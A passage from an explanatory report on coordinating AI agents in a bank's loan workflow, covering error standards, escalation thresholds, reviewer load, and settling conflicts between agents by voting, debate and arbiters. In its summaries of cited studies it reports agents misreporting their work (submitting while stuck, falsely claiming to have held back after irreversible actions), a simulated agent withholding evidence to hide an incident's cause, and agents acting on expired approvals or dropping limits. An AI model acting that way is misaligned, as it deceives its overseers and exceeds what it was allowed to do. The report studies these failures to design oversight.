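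**A small shared core with sector extensions** standardises only what nearly every receiver needs. The core might state whether the result is wrong or merely unreliable, which results are affected, the deadline for acting and whom to contact. A banking extension could add the date of a sanctions list, and a medical one the patient's identifier. RFC 9457 (2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, does something similar for web services. It defines a few common fields for describing an error and lets each service add its own.

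A2A could carry such a scheme. An agent can list extensions on its card and mark one as required, so anyone who uses the agent must comply with it. It is hard to decide what belongs in the shared core and what belongs in an extension. If a sector puts all its important facts in its extension, outsiders see only a vague core. Making the extension mandatory would shut out smaller firms that have not implemented it. Rival banking extensions would recreate the original problem.

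The core can also protect confidential details. The vendor could send the whole workflow a coarse code meaning "hold, reason restricted", and give the reason only to the bank's compliance staff. The payment agent would then stop without learning of any suspicion. A2A already does this in a small way, since its error for an unknown task covers both tasks that do not exist and tasks that the sender is not allowed to see. The specification text on General Intelligence Systems requires servers not to reveal that a forbidden resource exists.

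Coarse codes make problems harder to solve, because the receiver cannot tell whether to wait, retry or send another document. They can also reveal what they are meant to hide. If the vendor used "reason restricted" only for suspected money laundering, anyone who saw the code would know of the suspicion, so the code must also cover ordinary cases, such as an outdated list. There is a precedent in ISO 20022, the international standard for payment messages, which has codes for a closed account and for insufficient funds, as well as one that means only that the bank has not specified a reason.

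**Translation at each boundary** lets each organisation keep its own terms and convert incoming messages into them. It needs no wider agreement and suits older systems. Datalite's *A2A Agent Task* describes a commercial process engine that does this by mapping A2A's task states and results to its own.

The number of translations grows quickly, however. If *n* organisations all exchange reports directly, each must be able to read the other *n* − 1:

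direct translations = *n* × (*n* − 1)

translations through a shared core = 2 × *n*

Ten organisations would need 90 direct translations but only 20 through a core, since each would translate once into it and once out of it. A loan chain has fewer links, so the number of translations may be manageable. It is a worse problem when a translation loses meaning without anyone noticing, as when "no match" becomes "cleared". If the vendor changes what a term means, the old translation will keep running but produce wrong results. A language model could translate unfamiliar terms, but it might supply a meaning the sender never intended.

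| Design | Who has to agree | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal list | Everyone | Strangers can understand each other | Too coarse or too long; slow to change |
| Core with extensions | Everyone on the core, each sector on its extension | Common facts stay comparable and details can stay private | Rival or missing extensions |
| Translation | Nobody beyond the organisation that translates | Works with existing systems | Meaning disappears unnoticed |

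The available designs depend partly on who governs the agents. The bank can impose one vocabulary on its own four agents and negotiate a shared core vocabulary with the vendor. With an unknown applicant's agent, it can only translate between that agent's vocabulary and its own.

A small core with extensions is the best general choice because the facts that receivers need vary less than the seriousness of errors. Universal codes are still useful for protocol faults, and translation is still useful for older systems. The core should also preserve the sender's original report so that staff can see what a translation left out.

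### How far standards have got in 2026

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation for open-source projects, hosts both protocols and launched its A2A project in 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 of A2A changed the names of operations and task states and the format of messages. These changes make it easier for products to work together, but they do not define when a result is good enough to count as completed.

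MCP has addressed errors more explicitly. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a policy, introduced in the July 2026 version, on who may assign which error numbers. The policy reserves a range for the protocol itself, in which MCP has defined three codes for mismatched headers, missing capabilities and unsupported versions. It also forbids receivers from assuming what most older numbers mean. This should prevent new collisions within MCP, but A2A's codes start at −32001, in the range that MCP now treats as legacy.

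The US standards institute NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, emphasizing industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. A shared vocabulary for errors would fit the initiative's aim of making agents work together, but NIST did not name it as a priority at the launch. Engineers have also submitted drafts on agent communication to the IETF. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it, so even a draft that defined agents' errors in detail would not yet be a standard.

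Both protocols standardise errors in the exchange but largely leave users to define errors in the work. In December 2026 the bank and its vendor therefore have to define those errors in their contract. They could write the core fields as an A2A extension, require every result to include the date of the sanctions list, and agree on an address where the bank accepts corrections after a task has finished.

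## Deciding when to escalate, and to whom

An agent that doubts its own result, or receives a warning about another agent's, can carry on, stop or escalate. Escalating every doubtful case would leave the bank's staff little time for anything else, but never escalating would let errors reach customers that a person could easily have caught. The right choice depends on how likely the result is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much a review would help.

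### The escalation rule

Let *c* be the agent's confidence that its result is right, *L* the cost of an error, *H* the cost of a review, and *m* the share of errors that the reviewer misses. If the agent's confidence is calibrated, the chance of an error is 1 − *c*, and the expected costs are

acting alone = (1 − *c*) × *L*

escalating = *H* + (1 − *c*) × *m* × *L*

When the agent escalates, the bank always pays for the review and still bears the cost of any error the reviewer misses. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

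(1 − *c*) × *L* × (1 − *m*) > *H*

The left side is the loss that the review can be expected to prevent. Solving for *c* gives the confidence below which the agent should escalate:

threshold = 1 − *H* ÷ (*L* × (1 − *m*))

Suppose a review costs €5, an error in a customer letter costs €50 and a payment error costs €5,000. These figures are invented.

| | Threshold if the reviewer catches every error (*m* = 0) | Threshold if the reviewer misses 40% (*m* = 0.4) | Expected loss at 97% confidence without a review |
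|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 90% | 83.3% | €1.50 |
| Payment | 99.9% | 99.83% | €150 |

An agent that is 97% sure should therefore send the letter but escalate the payment. A single confidence threshold for the whole workflow would be too strict for letters or too lax for payments.

A worse reviewer lowers both thresholds, because a review that prevents fewer errors is worth less. An agent that is 85% sure a letter is correct should escalate it to a perfect reviewer, but should send it if the reviewer misses 40% of errors. The payment threshold barely changes, since €5 is still very little compared with the loss a review might prevent.

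Reviews have other costs too. They delay the customer, and a reviewer may overturn a correct result. The bank can include both in *H*.

Some cases must go to a person whatever the result of the calculation. If an applicant uses the right to have a person review an automated credit assessment, the bank can't refuse, even if the agent's confidence was 99.99%.

### What miscalibration does

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for a perfect reviewer and proves that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence in the agent raises the expected cost. An agent that overstates its confidence by five percentage points effectively lowers the threshold for letters from 90% to 85%. It would send a letter with a 14% chance of an error, at an expected cost of €7, to avoid a €5 review. An agent that understates its confidence by five points would pay €5 for a review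 of a letter with a 6% chance of an error, which has an expected cost of only €3.

Bias in an agent's confidence matters much more for payments. If an agent reports 99.95% confidence but is right only 99% of the time, it skips a €5 review and accepts an expected loss of €50. The bank would need several hundred payments with known outcomes to detect this overconfidence.

Confidence that never varies, even if it is calibrated, also can't help the rule select which cases to escalate. If the payment agent correctly reports 99.9% confidence every time, the expected loss is €5 per payment, and reviewing every payment would cost as much as it saved. The bank would do better to trigger reviews with fixed conditions, such as an account number that changed after the loan was approved.

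### Experiments on asking for help

Agents can fail to ask for help when they should (under-escalation) or ask when they could have managed alone (over-escalation). A single score may not distinguish between the two.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both in 300 database and software tasks. In each task, they left out, made vague or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information. Agents could ask a simulated human for help, a language model that answered only questions about that information.

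| Model | Gaps it never asked about: database tasks | Gaps it never asked about: software tasks | Irrelevant questions: database tasks | Irrelevant questions: software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 77% | 45% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 73% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 65% | 46% | 74% |

Escalating too little hurt performance because agents had to resolve every gap to complete a task. They solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they received all the information at the start, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

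The figures for irrelevant questions may overstate over-escalation, because any question that did not concern a planted gap counted as irrelevant, even a sensible one. The developers of these models have also released newer ones since.

Agents need to be able to ask questions while they work, as well as at the start. Claude asked about 11% of the gaps in a database task when it had only the description, and about 61% when it could also explore the database, because many gaps became visible only through exploration.

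*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, but the agent should carry out one and either refuse the other or ask for clarification. On average, agents failed to stop correctly in 41% of the tasks where they should have stopped. They failed 19% of the tasks they should have carried out, but this figure includes ordinary mistakes as well as excessive caution.

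In about 18% of the cases where an agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but did not say that it had stopped, so nobody would know it needed help. In nearly 3% of cases, the agent falsely claimed to have held back, sometimes after an irreversible action.

The escalation rule calls for more caution when an error would do more harm, but these agents hardly adjusted. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had seen it before failing in 74% of failures. A bank therefore can't rely on a payment agent to be more careful just because it handles money.

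The two best models in the study had almost the same overall score but opposite weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and correctly stopped in 65.4% of those it should not have. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and correctly stopped in 79.0%. On these figures, Claude would be a better choice where a wrong action would do serious harm, and Gemini where it would do little.

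DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how accurate a model's predictions had to be before it acted on them more often than it escalated. They asked eight models to predict loan approvals, hotel bookings and other human decisions, and told them how accurate such predictions usually were. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same family. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the right threshold is 75%, so GPT-5-mini would escalate too little and GPT-5-nano too much. The bank should measure this threshold again whenever it changes models.

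Better instructions can help. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave GPT-5-mini the cost ratio and let it reason for longer, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected cost, and its decisions were then almost perfect. But when they stopped giving it the accuracy of its predictions, it used a made-up figure, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. This suggests that calculating the expected cost is easier for the model than estimating its own accuracy. The bank could leave the calculation to an ordinary program that uses error rates measured on the bank's own cases.

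*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) provides further evidence for explicitly weighing the burden of asking. It describes an agent that compared this burden with the expected benefit of an answer. The agent satisfied users' preferences 56% to 59% of the time, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask for clarification, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked.

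Deciding when to escalate may be easier for agents with narrow tasks. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and directs them to the right service. In its developers' tests, the agent made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have made, and more than 90% of its handoffs were justified. A bank may therefore get better results from an agent with a short list of reasons to escalate than from one that has to recognise every kind of problem.

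### Choosing the recipient

A reviewer needs the authority to decide the case and access to the relevant data. The bank also has to decide in advance how long a reviewer may take and what happens if nobody answers. The response times below are invented.

| Recipient | Suitable case | Authority and access | Response time | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | A blurred payslip | Can correct a field but not waive a rule; sees the same documents | Seconds | Send the case to a specialist |
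| Specialist, such as a credit analyst | Irregular income from self-employment | Can decide loans up to a set amount; sees the credit file | Four hours | Hold the application and alert the analyst's manager |
| Principal, such as the applicant | Two payslips from different employers | Can say which job is current but not approve the loan; has the original documents | Three days | Send a reminder, then close the application as incomplete |
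| Compliance officer | Possible money laundering | Can block a payment and report a suspicion; sees restricted screening results | Same day | Keep the payment on hold and alert a deputy |

The applicant is the principal of only their own agent. The bank or the vendor is the principal of the other agents and has to name an employee who can decide on its behalf.

A stronger agent is often worth trying before a person because it is cheap. Suppose each check costs €0.10 and catches half of the first agent's errors. For a letter that the first agent is 97% sure of, a check would save €0.75 on average, so it is worth making even though a €5 review by a person is not. If the two agents share a base model and the stronger one misses 95% of the first agent's errors, the check would save only €0.075, less than its price.

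An agent can also hand over a task before finishing it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) tested a small coding model that could pass a task to a larger one partway through its answer. At equal cost, handing over partway worked better than judging the finished answer before deciding whether to pass it on. The test involved only one pair of small models, so it is weak evidence about larger agents.

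Early escalation can help people too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When an agent handed over a chat because of a technical limitation, the chat took 19% longer than a comparable one handled entirely by a person, but customers rated the service about equally well. When customers were already upset at the handover, chats took 41% longer, and staff were much less able to repair the damage.

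The recipient also needs a question they can answer quickly. Oracle, a business software company, advises developers to state what happened, what the agent already tried and what has to happen next. "Your payslips name two employers. Which one do you work for now?" is more useful to an applicant than "Income verification failed".

Silence should never count as approval. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an attack in which someone submits a risky request on a Friday, knowing that the system will approve it automatically after two hours. The paper recommends that an expired request be rejected or escalated further. For a loan payment, a hold is usually the best default, but it can do harm if the bank has signed the contract and the customer needs the money that day. These cases need a deputy approver who can answer in time.

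### How many cases a reviewer can handle

The check described earlier raised 585 alerts on 10,000 items. Reviewing them at four minutes each takes 39 hours, about a working week for one person. If the 10,000 items arrive in one day and each reviewer can spend six hours on alerts, the bank needs seven reviewers. If the check flagged 1% of sound items instead of 5%, it would raise 189 alerts, which would take 12.6 hours to review and require three reviewers.

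The burden of a review, *H*, also depends on the queue. If a reviewer is free, a new case takes only four minutes of their time, but if many cases are waiting, it also delays others. *H* is then higher, so agents should escalate less.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who can answer their questions. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which it can ask the person for or try to find in existing records. The paper proves that the best order for answering questions depends on all the waiting cases together, so no ranking that scores each case separately is always optimal. An agent with other work to do can also benefit from asking early, because it can continue working while the person answers.

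Agents can save the reviewer's time by searching first, but each failed search makes the next one less promising. In the model, if *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer, *a* the chance that one search finds it when it is there, and *k* the number of failed searches, then

chance that the next search succeeds = *p* × *a* × (1 − *a*)^*k* ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − *a*)^*k*)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the bank's records contain an applicant's previous address, and a search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. After one or two failed searches, the agent should probably ask. If it later finds the address itself, it can withdraw the question.

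Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 artificial cases, it cut average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the human reviewer always answers correctly, but real reviewers make mistakes.

### Automation bias and fatigue

People who supervise automated systems may trust the output too much and stop judging each case for themselves, a tendency known as automation bias. Repeated requests also tire reviewers, who then approve by reflex. Automation bias and fatigue both increase *m*, the share of errors that reviewers miss.

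The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. A bank's credit analysts may therefore be less prone to automation bias than laboratory results suggest.

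Experts can still become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more often and the rest less often. The effort reviewers put into their comments suggested that the increase came from habit rather than justified trust in improved agents. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and taking a second look when someone approves many requests in a row.

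Too many alerts can cause reviewers to miss more real errors. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of real errors when they face 585 alerts, but only 10% when they face 189 (invented rates). Both sets contain the same 90 real errors, so the reviewers would catch 54 in the larger set and 81 in the smaller one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also treats human attention as a limited resource, though its results come from models of reviewers rather than experiments with people.

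Reid and colleagues recommend three main remedies:

- **Load limits.** The bank sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer and monitors how long cases wait and how quickly staff approve them. When the load exceeds the limit, the bank slows the workflow, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers.
- **Triage by risk.** Automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. People review actions that are irreversible, unusual or potentially very harmful, as well as those the agent is unsure about.
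- **Power to stop work.** Reviewers can pause the workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools or switch to manual processing. Someone who can only reject payments one at a time can't do much about an agent that keeps making the same mistake.

Triage is probably the most useful remedy for the loan chain because it reduces the number of alerts without hiring anyone, but it depends on classifying actions correctly. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an approval screen may describe an action as "Update customer record" when it directly changes a live database. Reviewers should see what each agent will actually do, including any actions it triggers in other agents.

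Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that staff keep the skills they need to judge an agent's work. Planting known errors among the alerts can show whether reviewers still notice them.

### Circular escalation

Agents can also escalate a case to one another without anyone resolving it. Nguyen and colleagues give a hypothetical example of this circular escalation. It could also happen in loan processing, where a screening agent might find two dates of birth for an applicant and ask the document-reading agent which is right. If the scan is unreadable, that agent might pass the question to the credit-scoring agent, which has another record of the applicant. The scoring agent might then treat identity as a screening matter and send the case back, leaving no agent responsible for resolving it even though all three have responded.

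Loops also occur in practice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with access to email and chat could fall into conversations that kept consuming resources. A multi-level design can create the same risk. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a system for checking medical answers, a higher-level agent can reject an escalation and return the case with feedback. This keeps minor cases away from scarce experts, but the lower-level agent may escalate again if it learns nothing new from the feedback.

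A hop limit caps the number of times agents can pass a case on. *mABC* (2024), a system in which agents diagnose software faults, stops circular processes after 20 steps. A loan chain could use a much lower limit, such as three handoffs. The case needs to keep the same case number and handoff counter throughout. Otherwise, an agent that opens a new task for each handoff would reset the count.

A hop limit ends the loop but doesn't resolve the case, so the case also needs a named owner. The owner should remain responsible until someone else explicitly accepts the case. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that each escalation have a specific recipient and request, include the evidence, state what the sending agent must still do, and end with an acknowledged transfer. If the screening agent owns the question about the date of birth, it can consult other agents without giving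 up responsibility for the answer.

The owner also needs a deadline, since an agent may accept a case and then do nothing. In the loan example, the orchestrator could keep the payment on hold and send the case to a named employee after three handoffs or two hours, whichever comes first. That employee can ask the applicant for a new copy of the document, which none of the three agents had done.

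## Resolving conflicts between agents

When a bank's AI agents conflict, the bank has to identify the kind of conflict before choosing how to settle it. If the agents disagree about a fact, such as an applicant's date of birth, a new copy of the document that records it can settle the question. A new copy would not help if two agents both needed the last of the day's lending budget, or if two managers had given one agent opposite orders.

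| Conflict over | What can settle it | Loan example (figures invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Evidence | The document-reading agent reports a monthly income of €4,200, and the applicant's agent reports €2,400 |
| Resources | Locks and queues | Two loans of €15,000 are ready to pay, but only €20,000 of the day's budget remains |
| Instructions | Rank of authority | A sales manager tells the letter agent to write within the hour, and a compliance officer tells it to wait |
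| Rules | Law and policy | The bank's policy is to delete identity checks after one year, but money-laundering law requires the bank to keep them for five |
| Interests | Negotiation or an agreed mechanism | The applicant's agent asks for 6% interest, and the bank's agent offers 8% |

Using the wrong method can make things worse. If the agents negotiated over the income, they might agree on €3,300, which is almost certainly wrong. No evidence can show that 6% or 8% is the true interest rate. Some disputes mix several kinds of conflict. The two sides may be far apart on the interest rate only because they assume different incomes, so the bank should settle the income first.

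Evidence settles a dispute only if whoever decides can see it. In a simulated security incident that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, a commander agent with private instructions to cover up the cause withheld the decisive log entry from a forensics agent. The two agents' reports named different origins for the incident, and both passed validation. The risk that an agent will withhold evidence is another reason to get salary records directly from the applicant's bank.

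A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a resource until the agent releases it, and a queue determines which agent gets it next. A program could reserve €15,000 for the first loan and make the second wait until the next day. Locks can cause a deadlock. If the scoring agent has locked an applicant's file and is waiting for the budget, while the payment agent has locked the budget and is waiting for the file, neither can continue. The bank can prevent this by requiring every agent to lock the file before the budget. Locks should also expire, in case an agent stops while it holds one. An agent that resumes after its lock has expired could overwrite newer work, so the system should give the file a version number and reject changes based on an old version.

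Conflicting instructions are easy to rank if each one comes with a record of who issued it, what it covers and when it expires. Agents often lose this information. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents acted on expired approvals. When agents passed on part of a task, they also dropped or loosened limits such as price ceilings. Two agents can therefore receive conflicting instructions even though their principals gave consistent ones.

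When the law conflicts with the bank's own policy, the law takes priority, so a program can apply the five-year period for identity checks. If two legal duties seem to conflict, such as the duty to explain a refusal and the duty not to reveal a suspicion, the case needs a lawyer, because no agent has the authority to choose which law the bank will break.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

| Method | Steps | Main costs | How it fails |
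|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | An agent reports the conflict; the arbiter collects both claims and the evidence, applies the bank's policy and issues a decision | Keeping the arbiter running; a delay in each disputed case | The arbiter is unavailable, shares one side's mistake or has no authority over one of the agents |
| Fixed precedence rules | A program checks who issued each instruction and follows the one with the higher rank | Writing and updating the rules; almost nothing per case | Two instructions have the same rank, or no rule fits the case |
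| Debate | Each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasons, and may change its own; a vote or a judge then picks the result | Several model calls per agent | Agents give in to a wrong majority |
| Negotiation | Each principal sets limits; the agents exchange offers until they agree or stop; both sides record the same terms | Messages, time and information that may help the other side | Agents reveal secrets, accept too little or miss a deal that would suit both sides better |

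The choice also depends on who governs the agents. The bank can impose an arbiter or a set of precedence rules on its own four agents. For conflicts with the vendor, the contract has to name an arbiter. Nobody has authority over both the bank and an unknown applicant's agent, so the bank can only negotiate with that agent or decide what the bank itself will do.

### Voting and weighted voting

Debates often end in a vote, so it helps to know what a vote can achieve without any discussion. Suppose three agents judge whether a payslip is genuine, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

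0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The vote removes 72% of the errors that one agent would make. Now suppose that half the time all three share one answer, perhaps because they use the same model, and that this answer is right 90% of the time. Voting gains nothing in those cases:

0.5 × 0.972 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.936

The vote now removes only 36% of the errors, half as many as before.

Unequal agents cause a different problem. With accuracies of 99%, 70% and 70%, the majority is right

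0.99 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.906

or 90.6% of the time, much less than the best agent alone. The two weaker agents are both wrong in 9% of cases and then outvote the better one, which they rarely need to correct.

Weighted voting solves this by giving more accurate agents more influence. If an agent is right with probability *p*, its weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

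weight = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

| Accuracy | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

The bank adds up the weights for each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. An agent that is right half the time has no influence, since its answer is no better than a coin toss. The two 70% agents have a combined weight of 1.69 and cannot outvote the 99% agent, so the group is right 99% of the time. It would take six 70% agents to outvote the 99% agent.

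The formula uses logarithms because the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the 99% agent's answer makes the odds 99 to 1 in its favour. The two 70% agents that disagree each divide these odds by 7/3, leaving about 18 to 1.

*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) attributes this rule to Nitzan and Paroush. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that its weights are optimal when there are two possible answers, and that a plain majority vote is best when all agents are equally accurate. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that when judges are only slightly better than chance, the advantage of weighting, measured by a bound on errors, grows as the judges' accuracies differ more.

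When votes are weighted by the log-odds of each agent's accuracy, weaker agents can together outvote the most accurate one. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 80%, the two weaker agents have a combined weight of 2.77, against 2.20 for the strongest. If the three agents' errors are independent, the weighted vote is right 92.8% of the time, more often than any agent alone.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weights and states that they are optimal only when the agents are independent. If the two 80% agents always give the same answer, the formula counts one opinion twice. That opinion then always wins, so the group is right only 80% of the time.

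The rule also assumes that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. If only one applicant in 1,000 is laundering money, the calculation has to start at −6.9. An accusation from a 99% accurate agent adds only 4.6, so the total is still negative and the applicant is probably innocent.

### How often models share wrong answers

Real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the comparison of more than 350 models that Reid and colleagues cited, examined two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. The 60% figure given earlier for shared wrong answers comes from the smaller set, with 71 models. Random choices among the wrong answers in that set would have matched a third of the time. In the larger set, with 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42.3% of the time, compared with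 12.7% for random choices.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, but buying from different companies offered limited protection. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design, so a bank that picks the three best models may get three that make many of the same mistakes.

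How much a second model helps also depends on the task. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) measured how closely pairs of models succeeded and failed together, on a scale where 1 is the highest correlation the two models' accuracies allow. Pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 on difficult academic questions and from 0.26 to 1.00 on forensic tasks. In the most correlated forensic pairs, the weaker model could not correct any of the stronger one's errors.

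The bank should therefore test agents on its own documents and choose voters that make different errors. Three agents that read the same blurred payslip may all vote for €4,200 as the disputed income, even though a salary payment of €2,400 on the account statement could show that they are wrong.

### Debate and the pressure to agree

In theory, debate could help because an agent may learn from the others' reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two mathematical models of debate. In the first, agents use each other's answers to infer a hidden concept behind the question, and under certain conditions their debate beats a vote on their first answers. In the second, each agent updates its beliefs by counting its peers' answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) shows that the agents' average accuracy in the second model is a martingale, which means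 that another round may raise or lower a particular group's accuracy, but the expected change is zero.

The two accounts rest on different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other. Debate helps most when agents have different evidence, and least when they have read the same document and are only counting opinions.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of debate from the effect of thinking again. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. When the copies disagreed, they answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, or after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The table shows the number of tokens used, which are the small units of text a model processes.

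| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.1% | 1.0 |
| Five agents vote | 76.2% | 5.0 |
| Five agents reconsider alone, then vote | 77.4% | 6.4 |
| Five agents see each other's answers, then vote | 77.2% | 6.5 |
| Five agents see answers and reasons, then vote | 77.4% | 10.0 |

The full debate used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone. It made individual agents slightly more accurate on disputed questions but did not make the majority vote more accurate overall. The agents all used the same model and debated for only one round, so the results provide little evidence about agents with different documents.

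On disputed questions, agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered them before seeing other agents' responses, so many changes were not caused by the debate. When agents kept their answer at this stage, they switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing the other responses. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

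The number of peers with the right answer strongly affected whether an agent got it right. When the researchers controlled what an agent's four peers answered, the agent was right 5.6% of the time if no peer was right, 14.0% if one was, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were. A lone agent with the correct income would therefore have little chance of persuading a group that had misread the payslip.

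*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports that, in tests with a small model, correct agents in the minority gave in to a wrong majority at rates of 22.5% to 51.4% in ordinary debates, depending on the questions. A method that adjusts which agents influence each other reduced this to 12.5% to 18.3%. Telling agents to resist all influence is less promising, because Hao and colleagues found that one such intervention suppressed good and bad changes alike and did not measurably improve accuracy.

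*From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that a debate can end in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Unanimity may also conceal disagreement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal workings of four models after agents had given in to their peers, and found that in three of them the agent still represented the premise behind its original answer. One small model gave in 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when it could not.

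These findings suggest that the bank should record every agent's answer before any discussion and keep those answers visible throughout. If the agents have the same evidence, a vote on the first answers takes less computation than a debate and often works about as well. If they have different evidence, they should exchange documents rather than conclusions. An agent that changes its answer should name the new evidence, so that an arbiter can tell whether it corrected a mistake or just gave in to the other agents.

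### Arbiters and precedence rules

Amazon Web Services' design guide *Multi-agent orchestration* recommends a dedicated arbiter that acts only when agents conflict. Agents otherwise work independently, and the arbiter does not read every message. In more advanced versions of the design, a conflict triggers an event that activates the arbiter. The arbiter then applies policies that the organisation stores separately, and sends any case it cannot resolve to a person. The system records the arbiter's decisions in its monitoring data.

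Storing policies separately lets the bank change a rule without rebuilding the arbiter and review the rules without reading code. AWS warns that agents without an arbiter can deadlock or produce inconsistent results when they compete for a resource. This is advice from a vendor that sells the components, not a finding from an experiment comparing arbiters with other methods.

An arbiter can itself stop work. If it keeps open cases only in temporary memory, a crash loses them all. AWS recommends durable records and backup systems, and suggests letting agents finish current work during a short outage. That advice needs an exception in the loan chain, where an agent can finish reading a payslip while the arbiter is down, but the payment agent must not finish paying a disputed loan.

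The arbiter can be an ordinary program, a language model or a person. A program suits budget disputes, where the rules are exact. A language model can compare two explanations, but it may favour an agent that makes the same mistakes. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They underrated more accurate models because they marked down right answers that they would have got wrong. A model arbiter should therefore be at least as accurate on the disputed question as the agents it judges, and should cite the document it based its decision on.

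Precedence rules can settle many conflicts quickly, predictably and with few resources before they reach an arbiter. The bank might decide that a compliance hold outranks a credit decision, and that a credit decision outranks a sales target. If the compliance officer then orders the letter agent to wait, the agent can do so without consulting anyone.

The ranking only works if a program can confirm who issued each instruction. Otherwise any agent could override the others by labelling its message "compliance". Text in an applicant's documents should have no rank, even if it reads like an order. If two compliance officers give opposite orders, the bank could apply the newer one or hold the action until they agree. A hold is the safer default for a payment, because whoever gave the newer order may not have known about the first.

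Precedence rules are a poor way to settle facts. If the bank always preferred its own agent's reading to the applicant's, it would keep €4,200 on file no matter how many account statements showed €2,400.

### Why accuracy does not override a legal veto

Suppose the bank's screening agent, which is right 95% of the time, reports that an applicant may be on the sanctions list, while another agent, which is right 99% of the time, finds no match. If each vote is weighted by the log odds of that agent being right, the vote favours paying out the loan by 4.60 to 2.94. Yet if a match and no match had been equally likely beforehand, there would still be a 16% chance that the applicant was on the list. Real matches are much rarer, so the true chance would be lower. But the bank still cannot let a vote decide, because EU sanctions law forbids paying anyone on the list.

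A bank gives its sanctions-screening agent a veto over payments so that the bank can comply with the law, which binds the bank and not its software. If another agent has a better accuracy score, it is more likely to be right, but the score does not give it authority to let a payment go ahead. If it could cancel the veto, the decision would pass to an agent whose owner may have no responsibility for sanctions checks.

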